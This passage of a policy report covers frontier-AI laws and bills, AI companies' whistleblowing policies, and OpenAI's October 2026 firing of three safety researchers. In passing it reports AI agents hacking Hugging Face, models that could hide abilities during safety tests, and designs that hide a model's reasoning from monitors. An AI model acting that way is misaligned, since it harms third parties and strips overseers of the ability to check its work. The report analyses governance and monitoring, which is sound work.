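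The Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but the public has no right to see it under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, with names removed. The summary should give outsiders their first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

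### New York, Illinois and the bills in Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to Kodama and Chen. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature unanimously passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*.

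No federal statute yet does what SB 53 does. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. The draft would protect AI employees who report problems. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

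Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It deals only with people who report breaches. It would protect contractors as well as employees, which would fill one of the largest gaps in California's law.

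| Law or bill | Main addition to what SB 53 provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72-hour incident reports, more detailed frameworks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier law | Outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors, daily penalties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal power to halt deployment | Introduced in the House, not law |
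| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nationwide protection that includes contractors | Introduced in 2025, not law |

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would remove

The main dispute over these bills concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. The dispute intensified in the autumn, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with members of Congress.

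The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. It would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would remove most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as Illinois's audit requirement.

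The reported list doesn't include state whistleblower laws, so those protections might survive, but they would cover less. If federal law displaced California's duty to publish and follow a framework, an employee could no longer report a breach of that duty, though a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would also protect reports that a company had broken the new federal law, so the effect on employees would depend heavily on how much that law required.

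The power to stop a dangerous model caused the most anger. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explained that the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would give no weight to the department's opinion, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

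The draft also lists a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but that clause is not linked to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the current wording. Wiblin reasonably found it hard to see why the clause was there unless Anthropic meant to remove that power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have an emergency off switch. By Wiblin's account, it has not offered to let states halt a model's training or release.

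Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects several readers' reactions to the draft bill. Calvin thought it would protect the public less than existing law does. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the draft fell short of Anthropic's own policy proposal from June, under which Congress should not override the states unless federal rules meet or exceed the proposal's strongest measures. He also argued that the draft was weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting times and the risks it covered.

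Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill", and thought its provisions on auditors' access to information improved on the FRONTIER Act. But the draft didn't require the government to license auditors, who might compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding audit.

Bullock also suggested that the high bar for stopping a model could be defended on the grounds that a president hostile to one company could abuse a broader power. The worry is plausible for Anthropic, which had to suspend access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls, as The News International reported. Wiblin proposed letting state attorneys general go to the same federal court, so that no single official could prevent a case. That would keep the judge as a check on political abuse while removing the Commerce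 Secretary's veto, and it seems better than the draft on both counts.

### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of preemption argue that an AI model reaches every state at once, so states should not each write their own rules for building it. In a model statute, Ball warns that a "patchwork" of state rules burdens interstate commerce, fragments safety practices and makes competition harder, particularly for startups. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a similar reason for the three-year freeze, which would keep frontier oversight in one place. The White House has also tried to discourage state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, which directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

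Anthropic has long preferred a federal standard, but it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, reasoning that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

The burden of the existing frontier laws looks modest, though. SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts nearly all startups from that duty. The laws' different reporting deadlines don't necessarily conflict either. Suppose a company loses control of a model on 1 March 2027, somebody dies, and the company discovers this the same day. The report would be due in New York by 4 March, in the EU by 11 March and in California by 16 March. Reporting to all three by 4 March would meet every deadline, though the company might have to fill in different forms. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests or safeguards.

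Federal oversight has better arguments in its favour. A national law could protect employees who work outside California. Federal agencies can also examine dangers that a state cannot, because some of the evidence is secret. OpenAI notes in its compliance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. CAISI already has staff who test frontier models, and a state attorney general would struggle to match their expertise.

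These are reasons to pass a federal law, but they don't all require Congress to cancel state laws first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that preemption can take effect as soon as a bill becomes law, while evaluation methods and a supply of qualified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies might face no working rules, state or federal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

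Congress could instead write a floor clause, which would leave stricter state rules in force. Companies would still face several laws, but SB 53 could reduce the duplication by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chose this option could follow the federal rule alone, but breaking it would also violate California law. If the federal rule later became too weak, the office would have to withdraw its approval, and California's deadlines would apply again.

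## Company whistleblowing policies since the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who reports a breach of a purely voluntary promise may have no legal protection. They then depend largely on the company's own whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will treat them if they do. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish such a policy, after a dispute over the agreements it made departing staff sign.

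### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) over time. The Information reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep their vested equity. The company was therefore threatening to take back pay they had already earned.

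Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left the company. His refusal put about $2 million in equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems from inside AI companies.

The exit agreements took away much of former employees' freedom to speak, which should be greater than most people's because the company can no longer dismiss or demote them. According to a post on the online forum LessWrong that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life. Only five had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, though others may have been released without saying so.

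The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, and the company withdrew them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to back down from the threat to claw back equity, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. In July, insiders complained that the company's confidentiality agreements also seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides promise not to criticise each other.

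### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer might discover that a new model can hide its abilities during safety tests. If no law forbids building or selling such a model, the engineer has no illegal act to report. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

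1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
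4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it before going public, but they wanted to remain free to go public until then.

OpenAI responded by citing its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. Both were useful, but they belonged to OpenAI, and the signatories had asked for a way to report concerns that didn't depend on trusting the company.

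A draft report by a California state working group later seemed to suggest protecting people who report dangerous but legal conduct only if that conduct breaks company policy. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) objected that this limit would be highly unusual and would discourage companies from writing safety rules, since each new rule would expose them to more protected reports. SB 53 has no such limit for the employees it covers most fully.

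### The parts of a good policy

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 29-item rubric for judging whistleblowing policies. It gives a fair picture of what a complete policy would contain.

A whistleblowing policy should cover breaches of the law and of the company's code of conduct. An AI company's policy should also cover breaches of its safety framework and public safety commitments, poor risk management, and attempts to deceive outside evaluators or suppress test results.

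Protection should extend beyond current employees to roughly the groups the EU Directive covers, such as former staff and contractors. A contractor who runs safety tests may be the first to learn that the company has cancelled one.

An anonymous channel should let investigators ask the reporter follow-up questions. If somebody reports that a team skipped "the biology test" and the company has four models in development, the case may end there unless investigators can ask which model. The rubric also calls for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

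Investigators should be independent of the people they investigate and know enough about AI to judge the complaint. They should acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and the whistleblower should be able to appeal. In-house lawyers are a poor choice to run the process because their duty is to protect the company.

A company's whistleblowing policy should name the forms of retaliation it bans, such as dismissal, demotion and harassment. In an anonymous survey for AIWI's *AI Companies*, one insider expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A general ban on retaliation may do little to protect an employee who is no longer invited to meetings.

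Under the rubric, confidentiality agreements need an explicit exception for safety reports, and people who go to the press responsibly need protection similar to that in the EU Directive.

Finally, the company should watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after a case closes. If a case closes in May and the employee gets an unjustified bad review in December, a single check in June will miss it.

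Even a policy with all these parts may be hard to enforce. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it expressly says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally.

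AIWI also cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, as did three-quarters of those who received the commission's whistleblower awards in 2021, so the finding doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous.

### OpenAI's 2024 policy and its revision

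OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered contractors as well as employees, offered an anonymous reporting line and banned retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, even if they proved unfounded. On AI safety, however, it let staff report only work that broke a law or a company policy. OpenAI treated any other concern about a launch as a disagreement with a business decision and referred it to the team responsible for the subject, which might have made that decision.

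OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety. Staff may report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in red-teaming. An employee no longer has to point to a broken rule, which partly addresses the main complaint in the Right to Warn letter.

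OpenAI gives safety concerns a weaker procedure than misconduct. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

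An engineer might report that the company released a model without a safeguard its framework required. If somebody knowingly left out the required safeguard, that is misconduct. If the team read the framework differently, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the report is probably only a safety concern. The reviewers could then close it after finding that the proper people had made the decision, without ruling on whether the company had broken its promise. The engineer may not be able to know in advance which procedure will apply.

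The new deadlines are also firmer for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment. For safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and tell the person when the review has ended.

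AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the new safety category, the deadlines and the larger role for the Compliance team, which reduces the legal department's control. AIWI had sent its recommendations to OpenAI beforehand, but OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy, so it is unclear how much the recommendations influenced the revision.

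OpenAI's policy still has large gaps. It contains no right of appeal, no figures on how often staff use the system and no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of the company's lawyers and executives. It also omits some details that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, although OpenAI may provide them in practice. However, OpenAI seems to let all its staff use the anonymous line for safety concerns, while SB 53 requires this only for employees with certain safety duties.

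OpenAI also dropped a useful protection from its 2024 policy, a rule prohibiting staff from trying to discover who had made an anonymous report. In the new text, OpenAI promises to preserve anonymity and explains that it cannot see the data that would identify a person.

Anyone who goes to the press is in a weaker position. The 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its EU appendix mentions circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI was cutting the safety testing of its main models from months to days. According to February 2026 reports summarised by AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The tool reportedly compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had access to the information.

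### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate, unpublished policies covered illegal acts and other misconduct. Staff could report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, and research partners and evaluation organisations seemed able to use it too. Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to promise publicly to monitor and review how well its policy worked.

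Reports went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the safety policy. This created a conflict of interest, because the officer also interprets unclear parts of the policy and could end up judging a complaint about one of those interpretations. Complaints about the officer went to the company's president.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reduces the conflict. Staff must be able to choose who receives a report, and at least one option must be an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports and prompt notice of any that proves true and involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

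Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may disclose that the clause exists. With that permission, an arrangement like OpenAI's would have become public much sooner.

Anthropic's procedure is stronger than OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns because Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly and correcting any breach it confirms. But Anthropic's procedure covers fewer problems. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to train, but can't point to a breach, could use only OpenAI's procedure, though the review might achieve little.

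### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When AIWI assessed OpenAI's revision in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies. Google's code of conduct is public, and the company told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

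In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a poor reason, since job applicants and the public also have an interest in knowing whether the company's staff can speak. In the later survey, xAI said its policy covered breaches of law but not breaches of its own safety framework. Such a policy wouldn't cover an employee who reported that a model had exceeded the company's published limit on lying.

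In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies to try to change this. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts backed it at the start. AIWI wants companies to publish their policies first and then their results, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left. No frontier developer had published such results by January 2026, although in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms, 54% published statistics on their cases. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

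Non-disparagement clauses became an issue again in October 2026 at Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over the company's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had resigned, published the clause from a 2024 agreement and said it had no exception for legally protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause.

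On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts, but existing contracts still contain it. British law already voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure, but to rely on this, an employee has to know about it and be confident that a particular statement qualifies. One employee thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

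### The November 2025 scores

The Future of Life Institute gave each of eight companies a score out of 10 on every item in its rubric. A company's overall score is the average of its scores for five groups of items.

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
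| Investigations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **4.7** | **4.8** | **4.9** | **2.2** | **1.0** |

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.5, 0 and 0. The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much. All three had fairly good written protections but almost no evidence that the system would work when used. No company scored points for a right of appeal, measuring results or monitoring retaliation over 12 months.

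The high scores also warrant some caution. Anthropic had not yet published its policy and scored zero for making it accessible, but it received full marks on many items that outsiders couldn't check. The institute appears to have relied heavily on companies' survey answers.

OpenAI's full score for protecting disclosures to the press looks too high. In the survey, the company claimed to protect outside disclosure fully, but it cited only its protection for reports to government agencies. Its 2024 policy did not protect employees who spoke to journalists. Google scored 7 for exceptions to confidentiality agreements, after telling the institute that its clauses left reports to regulators "explicitly unrestricted". That claim is hard to reconcile with Kirsch's account of the 2024 agreement, unless Google was describing different contracts.

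The scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision. OpenAI would probably score higher on deadlines now, but its check after 30 to 45 days is still far short of the 12 months of monitoring in the rubric.

### The trade-secret objection

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic's position has varied, since it endorsed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable because an employee could take a valuable training method to a rival and call it a safety disclosure. OpenAI (2026) adds that its technology matters to US national security, and it forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

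One reply is that most safety reports don't need to contain a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system and cost the company its competitive advantage, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give nobody an advantage. If an employee reveals that the company promised six weeks of testing and did only two, a rival learns nothing about how to build the model.

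The objection is much stronger against disclosure to the press than against reports to a regulator. A regulator doesn't compete with the company, and OpenAI's policy already allows staff to contact one without telling the company first. The objection is also a very weak reason for keeping a whistleblowing policy private because, as AIWI points out, such a policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets.

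Disclosure rules are difficult to set when the evidence is itself a company secret. For example, an engineer who believes that a new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning may have to describe the method to prove it. Under the Right to Warn proposals, the engineer could not publish the method but could take it to an independent organisation with the expertise to judge it. This seems right, because the company keeps its secret and somebody outside can still examine the danger. AIWI already runs a limited version called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

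### Breaches of joint commitments and breaches at other companies

Neither OpenAI's whistleblowing policy nor the reporting rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mention joint commitments. An OpenAI employee could report a breach of a joint commitment as a safety concern if it created a risk of harm from OpenAI's own technology. Skipping a jointly promised test of a new model would probably qualify. Failing to share safety information with the other signatories might not, because the risk could come from their models. A breach would count as misconduct only if it also broke a law or an OpenAI policy.

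Anthropic's reporting process covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a broken joint commitment would count only if the same conduct also breached that policy. The Future of Life Institute gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic full marks for protecting reports about safety commitments, but the survey asked only about each company's own safety framework. The marks therefore don't show that any of the three protects reports about joint commitments.

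OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mostly do not cover breaches at other companies. OpenAI accepts reports of misconduct by its suppliers and partners, but an OpenAI engineer who learns that a rival has skipped a promised test has no way to report it under the policy unless the rival is also a supplier or partner. Anthropic's reporting process covers only Anthropic's own compliance.

The engineer could still contact a public authority, but it may have no power over a voluntary promise. Telling the other signatories, or an industry body they had set up, would be riskier. OpenAI protects reports to government bodies that enforce the law or have legal authority to receive reports, which would not normally include a private body. A joint commitment could protect these reports by naming an independent recipient and requiring every signatory to protect anyone who reports to it, including other signatories'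 staff.

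## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after searching for the source of a suspected leak. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they gave away no secrets and did nothing outside their jobs. Most legal protection for people who report breaches covers employees who go to a manager or a public authority, but this dispute is largely about contact with external evaluators. It began less than three weeks after OpenAI had promised evaluators much wider access.

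### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the work. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help analyse the logs. The visitors initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR published its findings on 26 August in a report that Representative Casar's office cited in a letter to OpenAI.

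The fullest account of events inside the company is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It reports that a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep the evaluators away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) made a similar complaint, citing press reports that OpenAI had supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Three days later Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

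On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Journal broke the story.

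On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being The Information's source. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts.

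OpenAI replied the next day that it was still committed to outside assessors and agreed about monitoring, but it stood by the dismissals. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter".

### What each side says

OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason, by their own accounts.

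| | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face hack and worked on a cross-company safety commitment | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Shared no company secrets and had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood | Communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job |
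| Wang | Worked on safety and coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development | Repeatedly accessed an executive's email | Had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason for his dismissal was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

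OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. It first accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. It later said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not published evidence for this.

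The two sides agree on some of the facts. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's internal Slack messaging system. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The two sides disagree about whether any secrets left the company, whether the researchers stayed within their authority, and whether OpenAI's stated reasons are the real ones.

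It is unclear what information was allegedly leaked. The Journal described it as the internal design of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean something quite different. In Wang's case, OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the email access itself, but didn't explain what the problem was.

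The disappearing messages are weak evidence for or against a leak. They could conceal one, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Their deletion may also have left the researchers without the best evidence that the chats were harmless.

### The proposed commitment on readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the Hugging Face hack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

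By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning.

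Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes this as an effort to broker a commitment between companies.

The proposal's text doesn't seem to be public, and nobody has named the other companies in the talks. The developers whose staff helped write the 2025 paper are obvious candidates, but their staff's involvement doesn't commit them to anything. No company appears to have signed such a commitment by early December. OpenAI says preserving people's ability to monitor models needs an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI", but that isn't a promise to avoid opaque designs if other companies adopt them.

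Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’* describes a different agreement, which Pachocki proposed in November. Developers would set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. They would stay within those limits until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This would restrict how capable models become, but a company could comply and still build a model whose reasoning nobody could read.

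Commercial pressure makes a joint promise useful here. Koch points out that two days after Pachocki warned against a race towards AI that nobody can monitor, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself says is harder to monitor.

A workable commitment would need to define "readable". Suppose a model now writes down 1,000 steps, and its successor writes down 100 and does the rest internally. People could still read the successor's written reasoning, but the dangerous step might be missing from it. The signatories could test how often a monitor catches deliberately planted misbehaviour, and require that rate not to fall. OpenAI has published tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, which might be a starting point.

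A test of this kind would also help with the problem of secrecy. The most direct way for evaluators to check a ban on certain designs would be to look at the designs, but these are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic, for example, tells its staff to share information with METR, with exceptions that include model architectures.

### How the legal tests apply

A claim under the Californian protections described earlier would depend first on whether the researchers made a disclosure. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and a proposal for a future industry agreement doesn't by itself reveal a violation or a danger. All three say they raised concerns inside the company about designs that could make AI harder to understand or control, and those warnings look like a stronger basis for a claim.

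Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. METR and Redwood are private organisations, even though OpenAI invited them in, and Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to such groups. Korbak could argue that METR was acting as an internal investigator, but that argument would be weak under SB 53 because METR's staff were not OpenAI employees and had no authority over him. The board member and the executive whom Balesni approached are much more likely to qualify as protected recipients. Balesni could therefore have been protected when he raised a danger with the board member but not when he raised the same danger with METR.

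The researchers would also have to show reasonable cause for their belief. Because they worked on safety teams, they may well count as covered employees under SB 53. Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" as well as a violation. The Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's own agreement that monitoring is important help show that their worry was reasonable. OpenAI could reply that concern about a general direction of research is not a "specific" danger, and it says spirited safety debates happen daily at the company. A warning that OpenAI was about to run a particular model without a working monitor would meet the test more easily. Korbak's complaint about METR's access is harder to fit under SB 53 because OpenAI had allowed the inquiry voluntarily.

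Finally, a protected report must have contributed to the dismissal. The timing is consistent with both sides' accounts, because the researchers spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation on safety, but the company fired them at the end of a leak inquiry that began after a news story. They have no written reasons for their dismissal, which would help them argue that the stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI could point to its earlier support for their work, which it says it "championed". If the researchers showed that a protected report had contributed, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

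Security staff also called in other employees, and how OpenAI treated them could be especially revealing. If one of them had used Signal in the same way but had never criticised the company and kept their job, that would suggest that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext. If OpenAI also fired people who had broken the same rules but raised no concerns, its account would look stronger.

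Several other facts are missing from the public record:

- what OpenAI's written rules said about contact with evaluators, and which messaging apps they allowed
- what authority Korbak had as METR's contact, and exactly what OpenAI authorised Balesni to share
- what the messages to Greenblatt contained
- who decided on the dismissals, and whether those people knew of the earlier warnings
- whether any of the three had contacted a public authority beforehand

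Bullock declined to take a firm view of the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared and with whom.

### Do the dismissals deter other people?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This evidence is thin, some of it is second-hand, and it comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

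The argument is stronger than this evidence because employees respond to the risk they perceive. In the invented example from the first section, a report is worth 10 to an employee and retaliation would be a loss of 60, so the employee stays silent once the chance of retaliation seems greater than one in six. An employee who put the chance at 10% before October and now puts it at 20% faces an expected loss of 12, which is more than the report is worth, and stops reporting. That could happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, because the employee doesn't know them.

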